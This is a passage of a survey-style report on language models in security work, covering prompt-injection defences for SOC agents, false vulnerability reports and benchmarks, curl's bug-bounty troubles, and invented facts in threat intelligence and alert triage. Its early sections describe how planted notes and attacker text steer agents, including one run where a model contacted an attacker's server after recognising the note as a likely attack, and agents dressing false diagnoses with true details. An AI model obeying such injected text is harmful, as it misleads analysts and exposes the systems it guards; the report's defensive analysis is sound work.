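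The main drawback of separation is the loss of flexibility. An analyst chooses each lookup after seeing the result of the last one, whereas a planner that works before anyone has read the evidence has to anticipate every possible result. Pasquini and colleagues say that defences based on fixed policies or expected behaviour don't transfer easily to open-ended work such as incident response. Letting the planner revise its plan after reading the quarantined model's answers restores some flexibility, but also some of the attacker's influence.

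David C mentions a rule from a discussion on social media that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. The news site The Record notes that the rule's author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents." In a SOC, an agent that read a stranger's web request would have only a stranger's access to the internal network, usually none. It could still write a draft for an analyst, but it couldn't search internal records or isolate a computer.

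### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve each action restores some of that flexibility, because the agent can propose a step that wasn't planned in advance. Approval can prevent a harmful command from running, but it doesn't correct a misleading report unless the reviewer also checks the evidence.

Breitinger and colleagues explain that a reviewer may not see the same evidence as the model, because software can pass the model text that a document viewer hides. In their experiments, small local models examined disk images containing planted notes. The software asked for permission before each use of a tool, but it also let the examiner approve all future requests with one click. The researchers consider these permission requests a weak safeguard because there are so many. In one run, the model contacted an outside server named in a note even after identifying the note as a possible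 attack, so a reviewer can't rely on the model to refuse suspicious requests.

A false proposal can also contain true details. Pasquini and colleagues found that their agents often added facts about the real system, such as the exact version of the installed software, to the attacker's diagnosis. A reviewer who checked these facts would have found them correct. To expose the attack, the reviewer would have had to ask where the diagnosis came from.

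### Whether the problem can be solved completely

David C, writing for the UK National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, warned that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated". He compared a language model to a confused deputy, a program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considered language models "inherently confusable".

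David C therefore recommends putting more effort into ordinary software that limits what the system can do than into keeping malicious text away from the model. He also warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and says that language models may not be suitable for systems whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk.

Models have become much more resistant since he wrote this, with near-perfect results on known attacks. But in the adaptive tests from November 2026, attackers still broke the most resistant model in a third of the scenarios, which suggests he wasn't too pessimistic. Kurakin and colleagues similarly conclude that defences shouldn't depend on the model's resistance alone.

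His position is compatible with protecting some systems. AIOpsShield can close off one channel almost completely where the agent doesn't need outsiders' text. A SOC often needs that text, so it has to judge how much harm a wrong answer could cause. If the model drafts a report for an analyst who will look at the original record, the analyst has a chance to catch the error, but nobody has that chance if the model closes alerts that are never reopened.

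## False vulnerability reports

A model can report a vulnerability that doesn't exist even when nobody has tried to mislead it. Some false reports describe a function that the program doesn't contain, and anyone with the source code can quickly reject them. Others quote real code but describe an attack that the program would stop. A reviewer has to trace the code to find out why the attack fails, which can take hours.

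Conventional scanners also raise false alarms, usually because a rule is too broad or lacks context. Ding, Dong and colleagues argue in their August 2026 survey, *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, that a model's false reports are harder to reject. Reviewers used to treat clear, well-organised writing as a sign of careful analysis, but a model writes that way whether or not the flaw exists. The survey's term for such output, "AI slop", also covers patches that don't repair the flaw and old findings that a model presents as new.

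### How a model comes to report a flaw

One cause is a request that presumes the code has a flaw. Ding and colleagues write that models report vulnerabilities in harmless code as if to satisfy the request, citing *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023). Ullah and colleagues found many false reports on harmless code, but they didn't test whether wording that presumes a flaw produces more of them than neutral wording, so their results don't show that the request was the cause.

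In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and the repaired version of each. One request asked the model to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines, and another asked it to identify potential violations. Compared with the first request, the second raised the share of vulnerable functions that the models flagged by an average of 19.6 percentage points, and the share of repaired functions they flagged by 18.3 points.

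The models became more likely to call code vulnerable but no better at distinguishing vulnerable code from safe code, so precision hardly changed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, incorrect flags rose by 23 points and correct ones by only 17. Shahriar and colleagues also found that models often changed their verdict from safe to vulnerable without identifying the flaw. The researchers limited each explanation to ten words, which may have restricted the models' reasoning.

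Familiar names can also lead models to report flaws that don't exist. Ullah and colleagues tested eight models on 228 pieces of code, some of which they had altered without changing whether the code was safe. Renaming a variable to "buffer" led to false reports of a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved. Models reported flaws in code that used strcat, a C function with a bad reputation, even where the programmer had used it safely. They also accepted unsafe uses of strncat, a related function that programmers consider safer. Changes to names and library functions led to wrong answers in 17% of cases for GPT-4 and 26% for PaLM2.

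Ding and colleagues credit the finding about variable names to *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). That paper studies mistakes in code that models write, using 230 Python programming tasks, and doesn't test the models' verdicts on vulnerabilities. The finding is sound, but the evidence for it comes from Ullah and colleagues. Ding and colleagues' survey is more useful for classifying these failures than for finding out who demonstrated them.

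A model may also overlook a protection elsewhere in the program. In one of Ullah and colleagues' examples, a function prepares a database query and returns it separately from the username and password that a visitor typed. Another function passes both to the database library without combining them. Keeping them separate prevents SQL injection. None of the models traced the data through both functions, and GPT-4 reported that the code was vulnerable to SQL injection. A tool that gives the model one function at a time makes this mistake more likely, because the model may never receive the code that contains the protection.

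GPT-4 and PaLM2 are very old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current products. A more recent test shows that the underlying problem persists in newer models.

### Amazon's Deception Benchmark

*The state of AI for security*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, introduces the Deception Benchmark, which tests whether models can tell real vulnerabilities from safe code that looks unsafe. The benchmark has 14,822 samples in 16 programming languages and covers more than 70 types of weakness. AWS scores 9,695 of the samples and mixes in the other 5,127 unscored to make it harder to tune a model to the test.

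In 6,988 of the scored samples, a small change in the code determines whether an attack would work. In the other 2,707, that depends on where the program runs. For example, the code may let an outsider make the server contact internal machines, but a network rule supplied with the code blocks those connections, so the model has to take the rule into account.

AWS wrote the samples for the benchmark, tried them on leading models, and made them harder until the models could no longer easily get them right. Several reviewers then checked each label independently. If they couldn't agree, AWS moved the sample to the unscored group instead of changing its label. A human review of 100 scored samples found no wrong labels, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. AWS keeps the labels secret, so outsiders can't check them.

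Twelve models each judged the code in a single pass, without tools. AWS used two prompts, a direct request and one that asked for a proof of exploit, meaning an account of how an attack would succeed. It publishes precision only as a range, from 52% to 71% for the direct request. The precision figures below follow from its published accuracy and error rates, which imply that about 52% of the scored samples are vulnerable.

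| Model | Precision, direct | Safe code flagged, direct | Real flaws missed, direct | Safe code flagged, proof requested | Real flaws missed, proof requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71% | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58% | 74.7% | 2.2% | 31.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57% | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 84.2% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 44.2% |
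| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | 85.5% | 0.9% | 32.0% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 87.8% | 1.3% | 63.6% | 12.4% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 54% | 89.2% | 1.2% | 45.2% | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 92.1% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53% | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53% | 95.7% | 0.2% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| Mistral Large | 52% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 20.6% |

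With the direct request, most models called almost everything vulnerable. They caught between 95% and 100% of the real flaws, but Mistral Large performed about as well as it would have without reading the code. Models also often ignored the network rules and similar protections supplied with the code.

These error rates don't show how often the models would wrongly flag ordinary code. AWS kept the samples that leading models found difficult, which partly explains the poor scores. If it used some of the twelve models to select those samples, they would also rank lower than equally capable models it didn't use. This might help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol flagged more safe code than the older GPT-5.4.

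Claude Opus 5 still flagged less than half as much safe code as Claude Opus 4.8. That improvement is hard to reconcile with Ding and colleagues' argument that larger models still predict plausible text instead of tracing what a program does, and so mostly become more persuasive. AWS didn't test any Gemini model or GPT-6 Astra, although it mentions GPT-6 Astra in the same post.

Amazon has a commercial interest in the result. It sells its own models, security products and the kind of cloud settings that determine the correct answer in more than a quarter of the scored samples. It would benefit if customers concluded that a general-purpose model needs a specialised system around it. But AWS says it didn't measure such systems, and warns against assuming that extra steps will supply knowledge the model lacks. The table also shows a poor result for Amazon's own model, Nova 2 Lite, which wrongly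 flagged 89% of the safe code.

### Why most reports can be false when errors are rare

About half of the benchmark's samples are vulnerable, but most functions in real programs are not. Suppose 20 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable. A tool with 95% recall reports 19 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 sound functions, it produces 49 false reports. Only 19 of its 68 reports are then correct, a precision of 28%.

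On a benchmark with 500 flawed functions and 500 sound ones, the same tool would report 475 real flaws and 25 false ones, a precision of 95%. With the same error rates, in a well-reviewed program with only two flawed functions in 1,000, it would report about 50 false flaws and at most two real ones.

AWS considers a model fit for production use only if its false positive and false negative rates are both below 10%, and none of its twelve models met that standard with either request. The next table applies several pairs of error rates to the example with 20 flawed functions.

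| Error rates | Real flaws reported | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of real flaws missed, 5% of sound code flagged | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| AWS's minimum standard, 10% and 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4, proof requested | 13 | 99 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5, direct request | 19 | 407 | 4% |

The last two rows aren't forecasts, because the benchmark's sound code is more deceptive than ordinary sound code. But a tool that only just met AWS's standard would produce more than five false reports for every real one. A tool that finds 19 of the 20 flaws would have to flag fewer than 2% of the sound functions for half of its reports to be real.

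### Warnings and assurances from a conventional scanner

Developers often combine a model with a static analyser, a conventional scanner that examines code without running it. The model can sort the scanner's warnings or use its findings as evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) tested what happens when those findings are wrong.

Liu and Gao wrote their own analyser for C and C++. For each risky operation, such as reading from a list at a given position, it records which checks protect the operation and what the function fails to guarantee. They then made some of these notes false. For a vulnerable function, they wrote that the missing check was present (a false assurance), and for a repaired function, they wrote that the newly added check was missing (a false warning). They compared the model's verdicts with its verdicts when given true notes about the same operations.

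The study covered 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions and 11 model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. The models deferred more to assurances than to warnings. DeepSeek's chat model recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes but only 64% when given false assurances. False assurances lowered detection by 19 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False warnings did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration. With false warnings, DeepSeek's chat model correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions, up from 67%.

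The models' written answers suggest that this happens because a model warned that a check is missing looks for it and usually finds it, while a model assured that the check exists often moves on. The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate request to verify each claim, it rejected 79% of the false warnings and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually detect a false assurance but often didn't try to unless asked.

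Not every model followed this pattern. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus disputed false assurances more often than false warnings. Neither had much effect on Kimi K2.6, because it called most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes. In a later test on new functions, the DeepSeek model dropped only six points, which could be due to chance, while Qwen-Plus dropped 11.

A scanner's false warnings may still add to a model's false reports if the warnings give the model nothing specific to check. Shahriar and colleagues told models only that an automated analysis had marked the code "safe" or "vulnerable". Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 32 percentage points more of the repaired functions when the label was "vulnerable" than when it was "safe". GPT-5.2 flagged 11 points fewer. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a scanner's warning should include the suspected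 unsafe operation and the reason it may be unsafe.

Changing the instructions did not reliably solve the problem. When Liu and Gao reworded them to present assurances as claims that the model still had to verify, accuracy under false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. When they repeated the test on other functions, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance.

Checking each claim in a separate request worked better. The model that judged the code then received a list of the claims that the check had contradicted. This raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% on 300 new pairs, without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. Qwen-Plus gained six points, which could be due to chance. The extra check also doubles the number of requests. Even true notes barely improved the models' accuracy, so a team may gain little from adding a scanner's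 findings at all.

Liu and Gao's notes came from an analyser built for the experiment, and each model saw one function at a time. Commercial scanners make different mistakes and describe them differently. The results still give developers a good reason to verify a scanner's assurances, which are easy to overlook because they require no action.

### curl's experience

Rejecting a false report takes much more work than producing one. A company can limit how many reports its own tool produces, but an open-source project usually accepts reports from anyone, and its maintainers, often volunteers, have to examine them.

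The best-known case is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its bug bounty, run through the company HackerOne, paid outsiders for reports of real vulnerabilities. According to Ding and colleagues, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, described the disruption from AI-generated reports in early 2024. By mid-2025, the project identified about 20% of its bounty reports as AI slop, and only about 5% of all reports were valid.

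By these figures, about three quarters of the reports were neither valid nor identified as slop. People also submit mistaken reports without AI, and maintainers can't always tell when somebody has used it. So although AI was a large part of the burden, the figures don't show that it caused the whole decline in valid reports.

ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reported that curl received seven bounty reports within 16 hours in January 2026. Some described genuine bugs, but none identified a vulnerability, and Stenberg said that dealing with the reports "took a good while". The project had already received 20 reports that year. It stopped paying bounties at the end of the month to remove the incentive for poorly supported reports.

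According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, the project also threatened to ban and publicly ridicule people who wasted its time. Ending the payments may have been more effective, because someone who hopes to be paid for one lucky report in fifty has little reason to continue without them. But it also removed the reward for people who did careful work.

False reports can also describe flaws that have already been fixed. Ding and colleagues point out that developers often repair a vulnerability without announcing it or giving it an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A model can find such a repair in the project's history and describe the old flaw as a new discovery. The maintainer can then search the catalogue and find nothing that contradicts the claim, even though the current version no longer has the flaw.

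Some AI-assisted reports are good. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred that had led to corrections. A May 2026 update to it quotes him on Anthropic's offer to give open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation. Shahriar and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, 14 of them serious. The ability to find such flaws is also useful to attackers.

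The best AI-assisted reports are now clearly valuable, but there is much less evidence about the typical one. More than a hundred good reports could be a large or small share of the total, which nobody knows. Maintainers also receive reports from people with very different skills and models, and a better model won't help much if its user submits every answer unchecked.

### Requiring a reproducible test

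Maintainers can refuse to examine a reported flaw until the reporter supplies a reproducible test, which is an input or short program that others can use to trigger the flaw in the actual software. A test for a buffer overflow might crash the program, and one for SQL injection might retrieve records that the user has no right to see.

Testing could greatly improve precision in the example of 1,000 functions. Suppose that it confirms 15 of the 19 real flaws and none of the 49 false reports. Developers would then receive 15 reports instead of 68, all describing real flaws. The other four real flaws would remain in the program, so recall would fall as precision rose.

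AWS's results show a similar tradeoff, although AWS never ran an exploit. When it asked for a proof of exploit, every model flagged safe code less often but missed real flaws more often. GPT-5.4 flagged 10% of the safe code, down from 81%, and its precision rose from 57% to about 88%. But it missed 34% of the real flaws, up from 1.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 missed only 7% of the real flaws but still flagged 43% of the safe code.

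This is only indirect evidence for testing, because a model can describe a convincing exploit that would fail in practice. Running the exploit would expose the mistake. But a model may also recognise a real flaw and be unable to write a working test for it, and a strict rule requiring one would then reject a correct report.

Ding and colleagues propose that software check every finding with at least two independent methods before a person sees it. They expect most false reports to fail the first check, but don't measure how many would. Their survey is more informative about which flaws are hard to confirm with each method.

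| Method | How it checks a finding | What it often can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Follows data through the code without running it | Memory flaws that depend on how the program arranges its data, and indirect function calls |
| Fuzzing | Runs the program with many varied inputs | Flaws behind a check for an exact value, behind many conditions, or dependent on a particular arrangement of memory |
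| Symbolic execution | Calculates which inputs could reach a given line | Programs with very many possible paths, and some operations on text or decimal numbers |

The test can also be wrong. Fuzzing often needs a harness, a small program that feeds inputs to the code under test, and a model may write one that doesn't compile or never reaches the relevant code. If the harness finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the reported flaw doesn't exist. A badly written harness can also produce a false finding by crashing a function with an input that the rest of the program would never pass to it. A maintainer should therefore prefer a test that supplies input the way an attacker would, such as through a file or network request.

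A valid test may show only that the program has a bug rather than a vulnerability. Some of the seven reports that curl received in January described real bugs, and a rule requiring reproducible tests might have accepted them. Someone still has to decide whether an attacker could trigger the bug and gain anything from it. If the reported flaw is a missing permission check, a test can show that one user read another's file, but only the organisation knows whether it meant to allow that.

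A test may succeed on a developer's computer even though a network rule would block the same attack in the company's real system, as in the benchmark's 2,707 environment samples. A test can also fail because the developer's computer lacks a setting that makes the real system vulnerable. The test therefore needs to include the relevant settings, but AWS points out that even then, a failed attack doesn't prove that code is safe.

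A team that discarded every unconfirmed finding would miss some real flaws. It could instead keep those findings in a separate queue and examine the most serious first. Ding and colleagues suggest breaking each claim into the conditions that must all hold for it to be true. For a memory flaw, an attacker's input has to reach the program, get past any checks, trigger the dangerous operation under realistic conditions, and exceed the space available.

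They would score a report by the share of these conditions it supports with concrete evidence, such as a line of code or a record of the program running. The score can mislead, since a report that supports three of four conditions gets 75% even if the fourth is false and no attack is possible. A list of which conditions have evidence is more useful, because a maintainer can ask the reporter for the missing evidence before checking the rest.

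## Invented and missing facts in threat intelligence and triage

A developer can often settle a disputed vulnerability by running a test, but an analyst usually can't rerun an intrusion to find out who carried it out or what they reached, and has to rely on records and other people's reports. A model that works from this material can make three kinds of error. It can invent a fact, such as an address that appears nowhere in the evidence. It can omit one, for example by leaving a stolen account out of a summary. It can also present a conclusion as certain when the evidence leaves the question open. Such a conclusion may be true, but the analyst has no good reason to rely on it.

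### Why omissions are hard to notice

An analyst can catch an invented fact more easily than an omission. Someone who searches the logs for an invented address will find nothing and can then ask where it came from. If a summary leaves out a stolen account, the analyst will notice only if they already know about the account or read the original records, which the summary was meant to spare them.

Missing records cause a similar problem. If a model searches for logins from a suspicious address and gets no results, there may have been no such logins. But the search may have covered the wrong hours, the machine may not send its logs to the SIEM, or the intruder may have deleted the entries. The model receives the same empty list in every case, so the list alone does not justify reporting that no suspicious logins occurred. A sound report would state which records the model searched, for what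 period, and whether the search ran correctly. The case should stay open until someone confirms that those records would have shown an attack.

### Extracting facts from full-length reports

Much threat intelligence arrives as long written reports, and security teams want models to turn them into lists of facts. Earlier studies reported precision of 83% to 89% on this task, but they used sentences or paragraphs of 18 to 106 words. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on 350 complete reports averaging 3,009 words. The models had to extract the attacking group, the campaign (the group and its starting date), the vulnerabilities exploited and the method of attack. The table gives precision, then recall, with no worked examples in the prompt.

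| Fact to extract | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking group | 87%, 87% | 89%, 89% | 89%, 89% |
| Campaign | 72%, 72% | 77%, 77% | 74%, 74% |
| Vulnerabilities | 67%, 87% | 69%, 90% | 72%, 90% |
| Method of attack | 53%, 75% | 68%, 74% | 67%, 83% |

The models missed 10% to 13% of the vulnerabilities, and about 30% of those they listed were wrong. A company that used these lists to decide what to repair first would waste effort on some flaws and overlook others. Mezzi and colleagues explain that a report about one attack often describes other groups and earlier attacks, and a model can confuse these with the main subject. In one demonstration, a model extracted everything correctly from a single paragraph but added wrong groups and dates when given the whole report.

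Worked examples and further training had mixed effects. Training raised Gemini's precision on methods of attack from 68% to 89%, but lowered GPT-4o's precision on group names from 87% to 68%. The models did much worse when they were given only a group's name and description and had to recall the rest. The best model recalled only 17% of the vulnerabilities the groups had exploited.

To measure consistency, Mezzi and colleagues repeated each request ten times with settings meant to minimise variation. The ranges for precision and recall were at most two percentage points wide when the models read reports, and up to six points wide when they answered from memory. Two points is a small variation in an overall score, although the researchers consider the inconsistency a serious problem. It matters more whether a model gives the same answer twice about the same report. Overall scores don't measure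 this, because a model can make different mistakes in each run and still get the same total.

The study also tested calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. For GPT-4o, the only model tested, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 13 percentage points for methods of attack to 28 for vulnerabilities. Giving GPT-4o worked examples raised its precision on vulnerabilities from 67% to 74% but widened the gap to 35 points.

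### What newer models have changed

In October 2026, *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) tested two inexpensive new models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and the stronger GPT-6.1-Sol on the same reports. In the main test, the two cheaper models found 81% to 98% of the facts in the reference answers, depending on the type of fact, but their precision was only 6% to 34%. GPT-6.1-Sol's precision on vulnerabilities was also about 6%. Qian's scoring penalised models for extracting anything beyond the main facts of each incident. This was much harsher than the earlier scoring, so the figures don't show that models have become worse since 2024.

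Only 1.2% of the items the models extracted had no support in the report. Another 65.6% were background mentions, such as a real vulnerability that the report discussed in connection with a different incident. A further 19.9% belonged to the incident but were missing from the reference answers, so many of these were arguably not mistakes. Other language models labelled the items, so the percentages are approximate.

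On this task, recent models rarely invent facts but often attach real ones to the wrong incident. These errors can be harder to catch than invented facts, because an analyst who searches the report for the vulnerability will find it.

The models' stated confidence is still a poor guide to accuracy. It averaged 80% to 90% or more, while only 5% to 32% of their answers were right. Qian got better results by asking the same question five times and counting how often each answer recurred. Among the group names that DeepSeek-V4-Flash extracted, the 30% that recurred most often had a precision of 50%, compared with 32% for all the names.

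But repetition can't reveal an error in the source. When Qian inserted one sentence with a false attribution into a report, the models reversed between 95.6% and 100% of their high-confidence judgments. Qian therefore recommends using confidence to decide which items a person should review first, and never as proof that an item is correct.

### Why threat intelligence leads models into error

Some of these errors come from the material itself. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose and security-specialised models on tasks ranging from identifying malware to recommending repairs, and sorted the failures into three groups. A later revision of the paper includes GPT-5.

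The first cause is misleading correlation, where a model treats things that appear together as connected. Microsoft often announces many vulnerabilities in one bulletin. When a threat report cited the vulnerability PrintNightmare, GPT-5 wrongly inferred that attackers had exploited all the others from the same bulletin in that campaign. Qian's background mentions look like the same problem.

Sources can also contradict each other. After the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers, some advisories said that Microsoft's patches fully solved the problem. Others warned that intruders could still access patched servers through hidden programs they had installed. A system using the model Qwen wrongly reported that patching was enough.

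The third cause is poor generalisation to new threats. The 2023 attacks on MOVEit, a file-transfer product, reached many organisations through their suppliers. A model underestimated the damage because it treated the attacks as a typical ransomware case with one victim.

Among general-purpose models, misleading correlations affected 20% of cases, contradictory sources 36%, and poor generalisation 34%. Security-specialised models did better on the first two, at 12% and 26%, but only slightly better on the third, at 31%. Software identified most of the failures by comparing answers with reference texts, and language models classified most of them. People checked fewer than 2% of cases at each stage, so the percentages are rough estimates.

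### Invented addresses and hidden ones

Malware often contains the address of a server the attacker controls, and malware authors disguise it to slow analysis. Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, tested whether models could recover such addresses. They put an address into 336 ordinary JavaScript programs and made 12 disguised versions of each. Eight of these versions encrypted the address but also contained the key and the code to decrypt it. They asked five older models whether each program contained an address and, if so, what it was.

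| Model | Invented answers, share of all queries | "Don't know" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 0% | 0 |
| Command-R7B | 0% | 625 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.11% | 94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.23% | 37 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.8% | 0 |

Gemini gave no address in most queries, so its error rate across all queries understates the problem an analyst would face. When it did give an address, it was wrong 12% of the time.

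A single private network address accounts for 206 of the roughly 225 inventions. Morales and colleagues suggest that models fall back on a plausible address when they can't decode the real one, but their totals fit a somewhat different explanation. Gemini reported an address in 38.5% of queries, almost exactly the share of programs without encryption, and it reported one for every such program. Nearly all its wrong answers must therefore have come from those programs, perhaps because it misread a lightly disguised address.

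An invented private IP address is particularly dangerous because it may match a real machine, such as an employee's laptop. Many organisations use the same private addresses inside their networks. Suppose a model reports the invented address as the attacker's server and an automated system searches the company's logs for it. The search finds the laptop, which appears to confirm the report, and the system isolates a harmless machine. Software can prevent this by checking that the exact address appears in the file or its decoded contents before anyone acts on it.

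The models missed addresses far more often than they invented them. They found almost none of the encrypted addresses, which made up more than 60% of the total. For most of the encrypted programs, they wrongly answered that there was no address. They could have answered "don't know", but GPT-4 Turbo did so only 37 times in 4,362 queries, and Gemini and Grok never did. The models had no tools in this test. An agent that could run the decryption code in a sandbox wouldn't have to work out the address by reading the code.

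### Detection rules written by models

Errors can also enter the rules that decide which traffic raises an alert. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models write rules for Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system. The models received a description of a network and its known vulnerabilities and, in some tests, proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how an attack works.

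Adding this code raised the share of rules with valid syntax from 67% to 75%, but it also raised the share with invented details from 2.8% to 12.9%. The researchers counted an address as invented if it wasn't in the network, and a vulnerability as invented if it was unrelated to those supplied. Most of the invented details were addresses. The models may have copied some from examples in the code and remembered others from published rules. The code also made the input almost eight times as long, which gave the models more to confuse. A team that checked only the syntax would have missed the increase in invented details.

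Ten people who worked with or studied such systems then judged rules written by DeepSeek-R1 70B. The researchers had already removed rules with easily detected fabrications, yet only 37.5% of the judgments were positive. More than 70% of the time, the participants said they wouldn't deploy the rule as written. The sample was small. Each participant judged only about four rules, and four participants had three or more years of experience. Those four were harsher and rejected the rules in 11 of 16 judgments.

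The main complaint was that the rules were too general and would trigger on normal traffic. One participant also found a rule that monitored the wrong port (a port is the numbered channel on which a service receives connections). Analysts soon notice an overly general rule because it produces false alarms, but a rule that monitors the wrong port produces no alert during an attack, and the SOC may conclude that nothing is happening.

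### The Oslo experiment

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) tested how a model's verdict changes when it can look up evidence. The researchers, from the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, used web server logs from an attack that included scanning and repeated password guessing, and logs from a period without an attack for comparison. The alert was hypothetical and contained only the words "Suspicious behaviour".

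In the first test, each model received the alert and a short summary, which counted events and listed the most active addresses and most frequent rule matches. In the second, the model could also investigate by choosing up to four searches from a menu of prepared queries and adding one of its own. It also had to search the text logs for keywords. Ordinary software ran the searches. The model then summarised the results and, in a separate request, gave a verdict or asked for one more round. The table gives the percentage of malicious, benign and uncertain verdicts, in that order, over 100 runs.

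| Model | Attack, summary only | Attack, with queries | No attack, summary only | No attack, with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0, 0, 100 | 100, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 100 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0, 1, 99 | 94, 0, 6 | 0, 14, 86 | 1, 89, 10 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0, 35, 65 | 95, 3, 2 | 0, 63, 37 | 1, 85, 14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0, 100, 0 | 81, 4, 15 | 0, 100, 0 | 0, 52, 48 |

With only the summary, no model called the attack malicious. GPT-5-mini and Claude 3 Haiku almost always answered "uncertain", which would leave the alert for a person to examine. Gemma called the attack benign every time, which is much worse because a SOC that trusted it would have closed the case. With the queries, the models identified the attack in about 93% of runs on average.

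Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* attributes the improvement almost entirely to the structure around the model. But the second test also gave the models access to log records they didn't have in the first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of structure from that of better evidence. The instructions also listed repeated login failures as a sign to look for and suggested "failure" as a search term, which suited this attack very well.

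The 100 runs all used the same logs, so the percentages measure how consistently each model handled one attack, not how many kinds of attack it would recognise. All four models are also small or old by current standards.

### Retrieval and exact citations

Retrieval means finding relevant documents or records and giving them to the model, so that it doesn't have to rely on memory. Meng and colleagues tested retrieval that favoured recent and varied sources. They also tested reasoning checks, such as asking the model whether its conclusion would change if the victim's industry or region were different. The table shows how often four types of failure occurred in general-purpose models.

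| Type of failure | No remedy | Better retrieval | Reasoning checks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old evidence contradicts new | 17.5% | 4.3% | 10.5% | 2.6% |
| Reports disagree about an attack | 25.4% | 6.8% | 14.6% | 4.2% |
| Model treats incidental details as causes | 13.6% | 10.5% | 5.7% | 3.1% |
| New pattern of attack | 22.3% | 19.6% | 11.5% | 7.9% |

Retrieval helped most when sources disagreed, while reasoning checks worked better when the model had drawn the wrong conclusion from its evidence. Retrieving more material doesn't always help, though, as the proof-of-concept code showed. Qian also found that a background sentence made models link a fake vulnerability to an incident in up to 26.7% of cases, even when the sentence was marked as unrelated.

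Retrieval also depends on what the organisation has recorded. Thurner and colleagues' interviewees attributed the limits of language models more to their own SOCs' lack of readiness and to overreliance on the tools than to the models. If nobody has written down that a server runs backups at night, a search can't find that fact.

A developer can also require the model to cite the exact record behind each claim, and software can then check that the record exists and contains the cited text. This is very effective against invented addresses and file hashes, but much less so against real facts that the model puts in the wrong place. The infostealer's file hash in the university alert would have passed the check, because it appeared in a document the model had retrieved. The software or the analyst also has to confirm that the record concerns the right machine and time.

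Exact matching is harder with written reports than with logs. Under a strict standard, Qian found matching evidence for only 24% to 40% of extractions, depending on the model, mainly because models used the standard name for an attack technique where the report described it in ordinary words. A system that rejected every inexact citation would therefore discard many correct facts.

Checking a model's citations doesn't show whether it missed a relevant record. A SOC could ensure that certain records are always checked by making the most important prepared queries compulsory, whereas the Oslo workflow let the model skip any query on the menu. Even then, the results may be incomplete. The workflow returned at most five rows per query, so it could have left out relevant events. Eilertsen and colleagues' software did record whether each query ran correctly and returned anything. A SOC could use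 such records to stop a model from closing an alert when a search has failed.

### The cost of answering "uncertain"

A model that is allowed to answer "uncertain" doesn't have to guess, but someone has to follow up on each such answer. The next table applies the Oslo results, with queries, to the earlier example of 1,000 alerts that include 20 real attacks. It assumes that analysts examine every alert the model labels malicious or uncertain and the SOC closes the rest.

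| Model | Alerts for analysts | Alerts closed | Expected attacks among those closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 490 | 510 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 166 | 834 | 0.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 128 | 872 | 0 |

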